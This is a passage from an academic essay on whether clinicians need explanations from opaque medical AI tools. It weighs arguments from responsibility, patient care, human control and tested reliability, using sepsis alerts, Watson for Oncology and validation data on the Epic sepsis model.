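The rule keeps it clear who is responsible, but it has two weaknesses. It requires no reasons when the doctor and the software agree, and that agreement can be worthless, as when the doctor's own antibiotic order has raised the score. It also lets two doctors overrule a correct warning if the software has detected something that neither of them can see.

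### Goals built into the model

*Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes Watson for Oncology as an IBM product that supported decisions by ranking cancer treatments. A ranking needs a standard of what counts as better. McDougall's worry in *Computer knows best?*, which Chan restates, is that the software may prioritize the longest life when the patient would accept a shorter one with less suffering. The doctor and patient see which treatment ranked first, but they may not see the priority that put it there.

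According to de Boer and Kudina, IBM had trained Watson on data from a single New York hospital, and Taiwanese oncologists noticed that its recommendations followed American prescribing habits. Patients in Taiwan often receive lower doses to limit side effects. Watson's preference for higher doses came from its training data, so nobody needs to have decided that Taiwanese patients should accept more side effects.

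Alert thresholds also contain a value judgement, and a little algebra shows how large it can be. Let $B$ be the good done by treating a patient who has sepsis, and $H$ the harm done by treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile at a risk $p$ when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, so the cut-off is

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

A hospital that treats everyone with a risk above 10% is acting as if the benefit of treating a true case were nine times the harm of a needless treatment. At a cut-off of 30%, the ratio is about 2.3. A patient who once had a serious gut infection after taking antibiotics might want a higher cut-off than another patient would, but the hospital has set the same one for both.

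Ezio Di Nucci, McDougall's main critic, argues in the DataEthics interview *bioethics professor it is about finding the middle ground* that Watson is better placed than overworked oncologists to take patients' values into account. But he thinks Watson should give only medical advice and leave values to the doctor and the patient, because including values in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. McDougall (2019) replies in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that the original argument was not a prediction of doom, and that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

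Di Nucci's division of labour is attractive, but a ranking of treatments is rarely purely medical advice. Ranking them by expected survival, for example, already means choosing survival as the goal. Printing the goal at the top of the list would be more realistic, so that a patient who cares more about something else can give the order less weight.

McDougall is right that a hidden goal can take part of the decision away from both doctor and patient. But opacity is not really the cause, since a points score simple enough to add up on paper could also put survival above everything else. Reading every weight in a model would not necessarily reveal its goal either. The weights determine how each fact about the patient changes the output, but someone has to document the model's provenance, including what the output stands for, why the developers chose it and who set the threshold.

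Knowing a model's provenance helps less when the model has learned from earlier decisions. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a "digital tumour board", a neural network that learned from doctors' past choices to score treatment options for breast cancer. A hospital can record whose choices those were, but the doctors may never have written down the values behind them. Someone would have to test the network on a range of patients to find out whether it favours aggressive treatment.

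### What patients are owed

Chan's argument, made from the patient's side, rests on the "Core Claim" that treating patients effectively, and with respect for their dignity and autonomy, requires being able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment. A patient who receives bad news may refuse to believe it for lack of information, and a doctor who can explain it has a better chance of starting treatment in time. An explanation also gives the patient some sense of why this is happening to them. Later, the doctor may have to persuade the patient to continue treatment despite unpleasant side effects, and Chan cites evidence that patients are more likely to do so when their doctors answer all their questions.

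Holm borrows a case from Bjerring and Busch that shows the argument at its strongest. An opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the expected side effects. She will want to know why the surgery is likely to work better than the alternatives. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but that doesn't answer her question.

Alex John London, who defends relying on tested accuracy, objects that doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody knows why it works. Chan replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium still knows the main factors behind the choice: the patient's unstable mood, the kinds of people in the trials, and how often the drug helped them. A doctor given an opaque recommendation doesn't know which facts about the patient influenced it.

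This reply is only partly convincing. A developer can publish its test patients' ages and sexes and its success rate, just as a drug company can. And a lithium trial doesn't tell a psychiatrist which features of a particular patient will make the drug work. But the psychiatrist does know what the lithium is for and why this patient is a candidate for it, and a doctor who passes on an unexplained recommendation may not know even that.

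Chan permits two uses of opaque models. One is for desperate patients who have little to lose, provided they give informed consent, much as they would for experimental therapies. The other is as a "co-pilot" that makes suggestions, like a spellchecker, which the doctor then confirms independently.

The co-pilot exception covers more cases than it first appears to, including that of a ward doctor who responds to a sepsis alert by taking cultures and measuring lactate. If the tests point to an infection, the doctor can explain the diagnosis to the patient without mentioning the software. Chan's objection therefore applies mainly to outputs that a doctor cannot confirm, such as a treatment recommendation for an illness that the published trials of that treatment never covered. Chan recognises that AI would be most attractive in such cases, because it might find something that no doctor could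 know or look up.

Chan suggests that when the doctor and the software still disagree, the doctor could tell the patient, explain that the software is opaque, and let the patient decide. This is honest, but it leaves the patient to resolve a problem that the doctor couldn't.

The argument from care succeeds for choices like the breast surgery. However, the patient is owed an explanation of why her cancer favours removing both breasts over a smaller operation, and a list of the algorithm's several billion multiplications would not give her that.

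### Human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind rather than medicine. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) proposes two necessary conditions for human control of a system.

The tracking condition requires the decision-making system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the final effect. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who helps design it or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) that others may legitimately hold them responsible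 because of those effects and their own role.

An opaque model seems to threaten both conditions. If nobody can follow how the model arrives at a score, it is hard to be sure that it responds to the right things, and a doctor may supervise it without really controlling it.

But tracking concerns the behaviour of the whole system, including the doctor. If the patient refuses antibiotics and the doctor cancels the order, the system has responded to a relevant reason, even though the software had no record of the refusal. An automatic antibiotic protocol would fail the tracking condition, however simple the score behind it. Software can also make a system more likely to fail, as the intensive care model in Bern did when it counted a lack of recent blood tests as a sign of lower risk. Researchers found that fault in the logs without having to follow the calculation behind each score.

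Tracing requires a person who knows what the model can and cannot do and accepts that they may have to answer for it. That person doesn't have to follow the calculation either. In a hospital, the knowledge and the responsibility could easily be split between different people. The data team may know that the model does badly after bowel surgery but assume that the doctor is responsible, while the doctor accepts responsibility without knowing about the weakness, so neither meets the condition.

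Many writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which no one has enough control over an automated system to be responsible for what it does. Others deny there is one, pointing out that we hold people responsible for damage by their pets, whose behaviour they don't directly control. Bleher and Braun think it is more accurate to say that responsibility becomes diffuse. Several people could be responsible, nobody has settled which of them is, and a gap opens only if the hospital leaves that unsettled. In Germany, for instance, the attending physician, the head of department and the hospital may all have to answer for the same bad outcome.

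So the argument from human control shows that a hospital has to name someone, tell them how the model performs and on which patients, and keep records that let others check. It does not establish that opacity takes control from clinicians.

### Learning from the model

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, ask what doctors gain from understanding a model, leaving aside what patients are owed. They call a model transparent to medical practitioners if some feature of it makes it practical for them, with their training and resources, to know the epistemically relevant elements of its decision-making. An element is relevant if it could make a difference to the practitioner's goals. The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" comes from the same philosophical tradition as Humphreys's definition of opacity. This definition of transparency requires much less than following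 every step. A black box paired with a second model that explains it can qualify, but only if the second model closely matches the first.

In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into it, learns that people of this ethnicity have a higher genetic risk of a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If the model had been opaque and she had deferred to it, the patient would have done just as well, but the doctor would have learned nothing she could use with later patients.

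Lim and colleagues think an opaque model presents the doctor with a dilemma. She can keep to her own plan, knowing that the model is right more often than she is, or she can drop her plan without knowing what was wrong with it, which compromises her integrity to some degree. The worry about integrity seems overstated. A junior doctor who defers to a specialist over the phone does not usually betray her convictions, because she believes that the specialist knows more.

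Lim and colleagues' best evidence comes from research. A model predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest for patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. It linked survival to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and researchers then built creatinine into a new score for deciding who should receive the treatment. This was a real gain in knowledge, though Lim and colleagues add that someone still has to find out why the link exists. The example also shows that doctors can benefit from a transparent model without examining it themselves, since a few researchers can study it and publish what they find.

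Explanations can also be baffling. Lim and colleagues discuss a hypothetical patient called Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, largely because he likes to play badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. That interpretation is generous, because the link to badminton might equally be a quirk of the training data, and a doctor who finds meaning in it may be inventing it. Elsewhere in the paper they warn of a similar danger, comparing software that justifies another model's recommendations to a skilled rhetorician who can defend any conclusion.

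They claim only that transparency has a distinct value, which hospitals should weigh against any loss of accuracy and which may count for less in an emergency, when nobody has time to reflect. This modest claim is convincing, but it doesn't show that doctors who use opaque models lack authority now. Their authority might weaken gradually if they stop learning from their cases and so lose the ability to tell when the software is wrong. Experiments would have to test whether this happens.

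### Advice and the cost of overruling it

A common reply, made by Blackman and Veerapen, is that such arguments confuse opaque advice with automated decisions. Di Nucci likewise insists that we distinguish between the tasks we delegate. Holm adds that no output, however accurate, could settle a treatment decision by itself, because the decision also depends on what the patient values. A patient might refuse the statistically best treatment because it would stop her doing something she loves.

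The reply refutes the claim that opacity by itself transfers the decision to the software. It does not affect the arguments from disagreement and care, because both presuppose that the doctor decides and are about what the doctor can base the decision on. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that most authors expect physicians to keep their epistemic authority and remain responsible, even after delegating many tasks to AI.

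An algorithm's advice can also become hard to refuse in practice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who performs a thyroid ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the specialist must write a justification, reassure the patient and take the risk that the tool was right. Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

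Opacity makes it harder for a specialist to justify overruling a tool. A specialist who knew that the tool had reacted to a bright spot caused by a scan artefact could explain the decision in one line. Without that information, the specialist can only record disagreement with the output of a product that the hospital paid for. Doctors in that position can still formally overrule the tool, but may seldom think it worth doing.

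### Accepting the risk

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, base the doctor's authority on accountability for decisions. In a 2026 commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that deciding what to do next means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and there may be no correct answer. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes their view that the clinician's lasting role is to own the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for what follows. Someone who will have to face the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that bears no consequences.

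On this account, a doctor can have full authority while using a model that nobody understands. The ward doctor doesn't need to know how the software reached 30% to decide, with the patient, whether a night of tests is worth it, and to take the blame if the decision goes badly.

Taking the blame for a decision is not enough to give a clinician authority over it. A hospital could make a junior doctor answer for every alert without giving them the time or information to assess any of them. The doctor would then be accountable but have no authority. Parsons and Rodman seem to recognise this, because they add that ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". A doctor needs information to reason about an alert. Parsons and Rodman also point out that trials and guidelines often don't fit real patients, so departing from the technically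 correct answer can be good medicine. To know when to depart from a model's advice, a doctor has to know which kinds of patients its developers tested it on.

None of these arguments requires a clinician to follow every step of a calculation. De Boer and Kudina's wording comes closest to requiring this, and only if the steps of a diagnosis include the software's steps.

| Argument | Replay | Model inspection of every step | Case reasons | Provenance |
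|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (Holm) | Useful to an inquiry afterwards | No | Yes, for unusual patients and shared decisions | Yes |
| Disagreement (Kempt and Nagel) | No | No; the software still could not respond to reasons | Yes, to avoid counting the same fact twice | Yes, above all the record in cases where doctors disagreed |
| Values (McDougall) | No | No; the weights need not reveal the goal | Sometimes, if the model learned from past decisions | Yes: the goal, the threshold and the source of the data |
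| Care (Chan) | No | No | Yes, unless the doctor can confirm the output independently | Helpful, but not enough alone |
| Human control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Useful for checking the system | No | Not for every output | Yes, for at least one person who accepts responsibility |
| Learning (Lim and colleagues) | No | No, though researchers may learn from it | Yes | No |
| Accepting the risk (Parsons and Rodman) | No | No | Sometimes, as material for the doctor's reasoning | Yes, to judge when to depart from the advice |

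## The case that tested reliability is enough

Reliabilists doubt that a doctor even needs to know the reasons for a particular output, as long as the software has a good record with similar patients. Alex John London made the best-known argument for this view in 2019.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London begins with the kind of expert that critics of black boxes seem to have in mind, such as a structural engineer. Engineers know how loads act on steel and can calculate the result closely, so they can explain why a bridge will stand. Other people can then check the decision and hold the engineer to account for avoidable mistakes. If medicine worked like that, software that finds patterns without a theory to explain them would look like a poor adviser.

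Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium now even though its mechanism isn't fully understood.

Theories about how treatments work have also done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that good test results are often a better reason to use a treatment than a convincing account of why it should work.

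Doctors' reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a neural network. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in clinical trials, a doctor adjusts the treatment from experience, often without being able to explain how they decided, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. With software, researchers can at least easily measure how often it is wrong.

The last step in the argument is that if two models do the same job and one misses more disease, a hospital that picks that one will harm some patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain enough in some other way to make up for the risk. People who quote the phrase tend to leave out that condition, which allows a hospital to choose the less accurate model if it can show such a gain.

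Blackman and Veerapen support this step with a point of logic. The models that people can understand, $E$, are a subset of all possible models, $M$, so the most accurate model in $E$ cannot beat the most accurate one in $M$:

$$\max_{m \in E} \text{accuracy}(m) \le \max_{m \in M} \text{accuracy}(m)$$

This is true but proves little, since the two sides may be equal. Hospitals also choose among the few products on sale, and only measurement can show which is most accurate.

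### The asthma case

Critics of opaque models often cite a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who found that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, it would have sent away some of the patients who most needed care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

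London replies that the network correctly predicted the chance of death under the usual care, because people with asthma did well with that care. Deciding who needs the care requires a different prediction, the chance of death without it. London therefore wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

This is right about what the network predicted, but it assumes that someone has noticed the difference between the two questions. Ordinary testing might not reveal it. A hospital that checked the network against its own past patients would have found it accurate for people with asthma, because its doctors had been sending them to intensive care too. A trial that used the predictions to send patients home would have exposed the problem, but it would have harmed some of those patients. A doctor who could see that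 asthma lowered the score would have spotted the problem quickly.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

London says less about what makes a process reliable enough to trust. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of this called computational reliabilism. A doctor has good reason to believe an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because the software that calculated it is reliable, without knowing how the software arrived at the number.

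The formal version compares a reliable process with an unreliable one that has so far been right by luck. If $T$ means that the next set of results is trustworthy, then

$$P(T \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(T \mid \text{lucky process})$$

A run of correct answers is therefore not enough. The doctor also needs grounds for thinking the answers weren't luck, and Durán and Jongsma take four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the software's answers with known solutions and real-world measurements. They can vary the model to see whether a result holds or depends on a quirk of how they built it. They can look at where similar software has succeeded and failed. Experts can also judge the software and its results.

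A hospital could assess the sepsis model's reliability without anyone having to follow its calculation. It might compare past scores with which patients went on to develop sepsis, and retrain the model on a different year's records to see whether it still picks out the same patients. It might also ask other hospitals how the product had performed, and have infection specialists review a sample of alerts.

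Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't solve the problem of opacity. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first program's reading of a scan, the doctor has two programs to trust, and the heat map may look convincing while leaving out something important. This is a good reason not to accept such explanations without checking them, but it doesn't apply to a score like CURB-65, which needs no second program. A hospital could also test the explaining program and, by Durán and Jongsma's own standard, believe it if it proved reliable, so their theory gives no reason to do without explanations.

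They seem somewhat inclined to agree. Later in the paper they propose transparency as an additional sign of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which says computational reliabilism "does not require transparency".

They are clearer that believing an output does not settle what to do about it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the algorithm. So reliability can justify the ward doctor in believing the 30% figure without settling whether to treat.

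Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) take up this gap between belief and action, among other points, in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list two worries their critics shared: whether computational reliabilism has merit as an alternative to transparency, and whether reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

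### Diagnoses of unknown cause

Although their review found the literature divided, Blackman and Veerapen agree with London about decision support. They do, however, find a compelling case against black boxes that make decisions without a clinician. The debate has continued since their review, and *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) links the debate's latest revival to the growing use of certified AI tools.

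Blackman and Veerapen add a comparison with diagnoses that doctors already make without knowing the cause. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when they can't find a cause, and they make diagnoses of exclusion by ruling out the alternatives and settling on what remains. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Yet they found nobody arguing that such patients cannot give informed consent to treatment, and they suspect critics of holding software to a double standard.

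The comparison is a stronger argument against requiring doctors to know the mechanism of a disease than against requiring them to know the reasons for an output. A doctor who tells a patient that her hives are idiopathic can still describe the tests that ruled out an allergy. A diagnosis of exclusion comes with such reasons almost by definition, even though the cause of the disease is unknown. A doctor who receives an unexplained alert doesn't know the grounds for its conclusion.

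Blackman and Veerapen offer a second comparison, with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors use them all the time without following them blindly. Blackman and Veerapen prefer this to Durán and Jongsma's comparison with MRI scanners because radiologists understand the physics of MRI. It is a better comparison, but a guideline usually names the patients it applies to. A doctor can see that a recommendation for adults with high blood pressure doesn't cover a pregnant woman. An opaque score doesn't come with a statement of which patients it covers unless the developer writes one.

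Proponents also argue that clinicians never need an explanation of a recommended treatment. A clinician who knows enough to weigh the recommendation against other evidence can do so without an explanation, and one who knows nothing else about the matter couldn't judge an explanation anyway. This overlooks doctors who know the patient well but have a poor understanding of the model. If such a doctor learned that antibiotics had raised the sepsis score, they would know at once that this meant little after surgery.

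### Where the comparison with lithium breaks down

A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works in the brain. Similarly, a doctor using a sepsis model might not know why a falling platelet count goes with infection. But if the model is opaque, the doctor also doesn't know whether the platelet count affected the score at all. London's history of medicine shows that doctors can manage without knowing the underlying mechanism, but not that they can manage equally well when they also don't know what affected the score. To that extent, Chan's reply about lithium succeeds.

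Drugs also perform more consistently across settings than models do. Blackman and Veerapen quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who observes that people often apply the results of drug trials to ordinary practice, while a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. Grote's example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

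Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local cameras, laboratories and habits of ordering tests. In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, Boge and Mosig (2024) describe a system for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to recognise images from an emergency room's machine. Pneumonia was more common among patients there, so this improved the system's results on its developers' data. It would be useless in a hospital without that machine.

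Blackman and Veerapen answer that poor results in new places reflect the quality of a model and its training data, and that a model that explains its outputs may do no better there. This is mostly convincing, and London also wants tests on several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals. But the need for such tests changes what the comparison with lithium supports. Doctors in many countries can learn from one good trial that lithium works, whereas a hospital may have to test a model again when it buys the model, when the supplier updates it and when the laboratory changes its equipment.

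The comparison is weakest for software that recommends treatments. A hospital can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right. It can't check a recommendation in the same way, because each patient gets one course of treatment and nobody sees how she would have done on another. Records can show how often the software agreed with experts, but the experts may have been wrong. Even the right dose of chemotherapy, in Durán and Jongsma's example, is not something a hospital can look up afterwards. To learn whether following the software's advice helps, someone has to randomly assign patients to care with or without it, and until then there is no tested reliability to rely on.

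Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, make a similar distinction. They suggest that a list of influential facts may be enough when a doctor only needs to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires explaining the mechanism or what would have changed the result.

### The Epic model's record

The Epic sepsis model is a practical example of testing an algorithm's reliability. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers then measured how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from patients without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level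 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results for the first version ranged from 0.83 down to 0.47, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

These results did not match Epic's internal validation. Besides the use of antibiotics as a predictor, Wong and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the model may not have generalised well to new hospitals, and Epic's validation used outcome labels that didn't come from clinical criteria, which can make a model look more accurate than it is.

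The second version is better. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients at four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for each hospital stay | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when catching 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time the outside results broadly matched the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic, the developer, had reported at three sites. Still, more than 100 health care organisations were using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 that had adopted the second.

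This history gives reliabilists some support. The version nobody can follow did better than the simpler one, which failed. Researchers discovered that failure by comparing scores with patients' outcomes, without needing an explanation of any alert.

But the testing came late. Hospitals were already using the first version on patients when outsiders showed how poor it could be. The second came out in 2022, and Wong and colleagues published the first large validation of it across several health systems in February 2026. They add that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally. Doctors in those hospitals can't rely on tested reliability, because nobody has tested the model there. If Epic had told doctors at the start that antibiotics raised the score, some would probably have seen the problem without waiting for a study.

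The averages also hide differences that would matter to the ward doctor. Wong and colleagues think that the second version probably works better for sepsis that patients arrive with than for sepsis that begins in hospital, which is the risk for a patient two days after a bowel operation. The figures also leave out some patients, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, this excluded 30.1% of the hospital stays with sepsis.

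Few past alerts will have been for patients much like this one. Suppose the hospital has had 10,000 alerts, but only 12 were for patients who looked well two days after bowel surgery, and 3 of those patients had sepsis. That is a rate of 25%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The doctor could instead use the record for all 10,000 alerts, which is far more precise, but most of those patients were not much like her.

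### Lemons, limes and unexplained failures

Boge and Mosig argue from the history of scurvy that reliability is not enough, even after a proper trial. In the 18th century, James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, in what many regard as the first controlled trial. Nobody acted on the finding for another half century, and doctors disputed it for more than a century after that because the cure kept failing for reasons nobody understood. Boiling the juice or storing it in contact with copper made it ineffective, and limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C in the 20th century explained these failures and ended the dispute.

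On this view, lithium today is like lemons as a treatment for scurvy before vitamin C was discovered. It works, but researchers can't tell which of its effects on the body help the patient and which only cause side effects, so they don't know how to improve it. Boge and Mosig expect unexplained AI systems to have the same problem when they start to fail in practice. Mattioli and Pelillo present this as a reply to London, although the reliabilists Boge and Mosig cite are Durán and Jongsma.

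The scurvy story is a good argument for research but a weaker one against using a treatment that works. If a ship's surgeon had refused to hand out lemons until chemists found vitamin C, sailors would have died. The surgeon didn't need chemistry to learn that the juice shouldn't be boiled, because a few more trials could have shown that.

Boge and Mosig answer that last point. A cure or a model might fail under endless conditions, and without some idea of how it works, nobody knows which ones to test. A team could quickly test the X-ray system on images from other machines, but it might never think to do so unless it suspected that the system was recognising the emergency room's machine. Explanations can therefore improve the testing that reliabilists depend on.

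The explanations have to be testable. If a heat map marks part of a tissue sample as the reason for a cancer diagnosis, Boge and Mosig want researchers to treat "the marked area contains the tumour" as a hypothesis and check it by staining the tissue or looking for cancer mutations there. This would largely answer Durán and Jongsma's worry about trusting a second program. Pathologists with a tissue sample could run these tests, but a doctor responding to an alert at 3 a.m. could not. Boge and Mosig found that researchers had not systematically run such tests, even where they could have. They also accept that some systems may perform well for years without an explanation, and that building a model around an explanation may not make the model more accurate.

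### Accuracy and the patients who get treated

London's claim that a less accurate model harms patients assumes that a more accurate one helps them. The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, deny that greater accuracy necessarily helps. A model affects patients only when a clinician acts on its output, and people respond differently to software than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. If doctors tend to ignore a model they can't understand, its extra accuracy may be wasted. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that preferring the accurate black box could also be a "lethal prejudice", the phrase London used for the opposite preference.

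In an invented example, a hospital has 500 patients with a dangerous infection and can buy either of two models. The opaque one detects 85% of cases and the clearer one 80%, so the opaque model finds 25 more patients. But doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 90% of the clearer model's, so they act on 340 cases with the opaque model and 360 with the clearer one.

| | Opaque model | Clearer model |
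|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 500 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 425 | 400 |
| Share that doctors act on | 80% | 90% |
| Patients treated because of an alert | 340 | 360 |

The less accurate model gets 20 more patients treated. This result depends heavily on the made-up percentages. The opaque model would lead to more patients being treated if doctors acted on more than about 85% of its correct alerts, and a hospital might persuade them to do so by showing them the model's record.

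Suppose also that both models raise four false alerts for every correct one, a ratio within the range Wong and colleagues found for the Epic model, and that doctors act on false alerts as readily as on correct ones. They would then treat 1,360 patients needlessly with the opaque model and 1,440 with the clearer one. Using the clearer model to treat 20 more infected patients would therefore mean 80 more needless treatments. That is justified only if treating a real infection does more than four times as much good as a needless treatment does harm. An explanation that only makes doctors readier to act may therefore be no improvement, and its value depends on whether it helps them tell correct alerts from false ones.

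This objection defeats the claim that the more accurate model is always better for patients, but London asks for more than accuracy. Before hospitals adopt a system, London wants trials that compare it with standard care and measure results that matter to patients. Such a trial already reflects how doctors respond, because it measures what happens to patients after their doctors act on some alerts and ignore others.

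Boge and Mosig cite a review of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice over about five years, of which 81% reported a positive result. Most were small, with a median of 359 patients, and few covered several centres. Two of the larger trials are more persuasive. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 people having breast screening, AI-supported reading found about as many cancers as the usual method and cut the workload by 44%. In the other, with more than 15,000 patients, alerts from a model that analysed heart tracings led to fewer deaths within 90 days.

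Results like these are a strong reason to use those tools, even if no one can explain their outputs. The evidence for the second Epic model is weaker, because Wong and colleagues measured how well it predicted sepsis but did not design their study to find out whether fewer patients died.

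## The case for giving clinicians the basis and not every step

A trial can show a hospital that a tool helps patients on average, but the ward doctor may still have only an unexplained figure, such as 30%, to go on. On the intermediate view, clinicians have authority over a decision if they know enough to judge the algorithm's output and challenge it, and they need to know more when a mistake would do more harm. In practice, this means telling them where the output came from and the reasons for it in the particular case, but not every step of the calculation. Versions of this view differ mainly over who should supply the information and who should receive it.

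### Vouching for the tool

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think both sides of the debate about black boxes have focused too much on the technology. A doctor who has no reason to trust the people who built and installed a system will get little use from its accuracy score or a heat map. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which patients sign a surgical consent form because they already trust the training, licensing and peer oversight behind the surgeon, not because the form persuades them.

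Theunissen and Browning therefore want doctors to have an institutional explanation, in which the people who designed and deployed a system say why a clinician should rely on it for this task in this setting. The explanation covers how they built and tested the system, what part clinicians played, which values went into it and how often someone will check it. The duty falls on developers as well as hospitals, since a hospital can't vouch for choices that developers haven't disclosed.

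They apply this to the pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as lower-risk. A list of the most influential facts would have put asthma near the top without explaining why it lowered the predicted risk, because no single input represented aggressive treatment. Someone had to tell the doctors what care the prediction assumed. That seems right, although the list would have prompted the doctors to ask.

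An institutional explanation also goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the model was unchanged even though the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge had changed. Theunissen and Browning therefore want the explanation to include a schedule of audits.

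For the sepsis alert, the doctor might see a short page of background on the score. The doctor could learn from it that the hospital tuned the model on its own patients and last checked it in March, that about 30 in 100 patients with this score turn out to have sepsis, and that the model does worse when the infection begins in hospital. The page could also explain that the hospital set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases because a lower threshold would have produced too many false alarms. Choosing that threshold was a value judgement, and a doctor who knew about it would not be reassured by the absence of an alert.

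But the page would be the same for every patient, so it couldn't give the reasons for one patient's score, and the ward doctor needs both the page and those reasons. Theunissen and Browning hold that explanations of single outputs become useful once clinicians have good grounds to trust the institution.

Clinicians also have to be able to pass the explanation on to patients. A friend of one of the two authors had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when staff told her that a machine learning system predicted another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. They couldn't say how its developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it, and she found them very pushy. This is one anecdote, told from the patient's side, but better-informed staff could have discussed with her how far to trust the prediction, and then whether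 the benefit was worth more chemotherapy to her.

### Being able to contest a diagnosis

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (a different Holm from the one who treats an algorithm's output as evidence) start from the patient. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), they argue that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis that comes from an AI system, and that we should understand explainability as whatever makes this possible. A patient needs four kinds of information:

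- how the system uses data
- what biases it may have
- how well it performs
- how the system and the health professionals divide the work

Ploug and Holm derive thirteen specific requirements from these. They argue that contestability requires less than some definitions of explainability, and that it does not reduce performance. A hospital can supply most of this information without examining the model's internal workings.

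Suppose the ward patient asks why she can't go home. The doctor could tell her that the software used her pulse, her blood counts and the antibiotics she had around the operation. The doctor could add that the developers tested it on surgical patients, but on few as old as she is, and that 70 of every 100 people with this alert never get sepsis. The doctor could also explain that the software only raised the alert, and that the doctor has examined her and will decide with her about tests.

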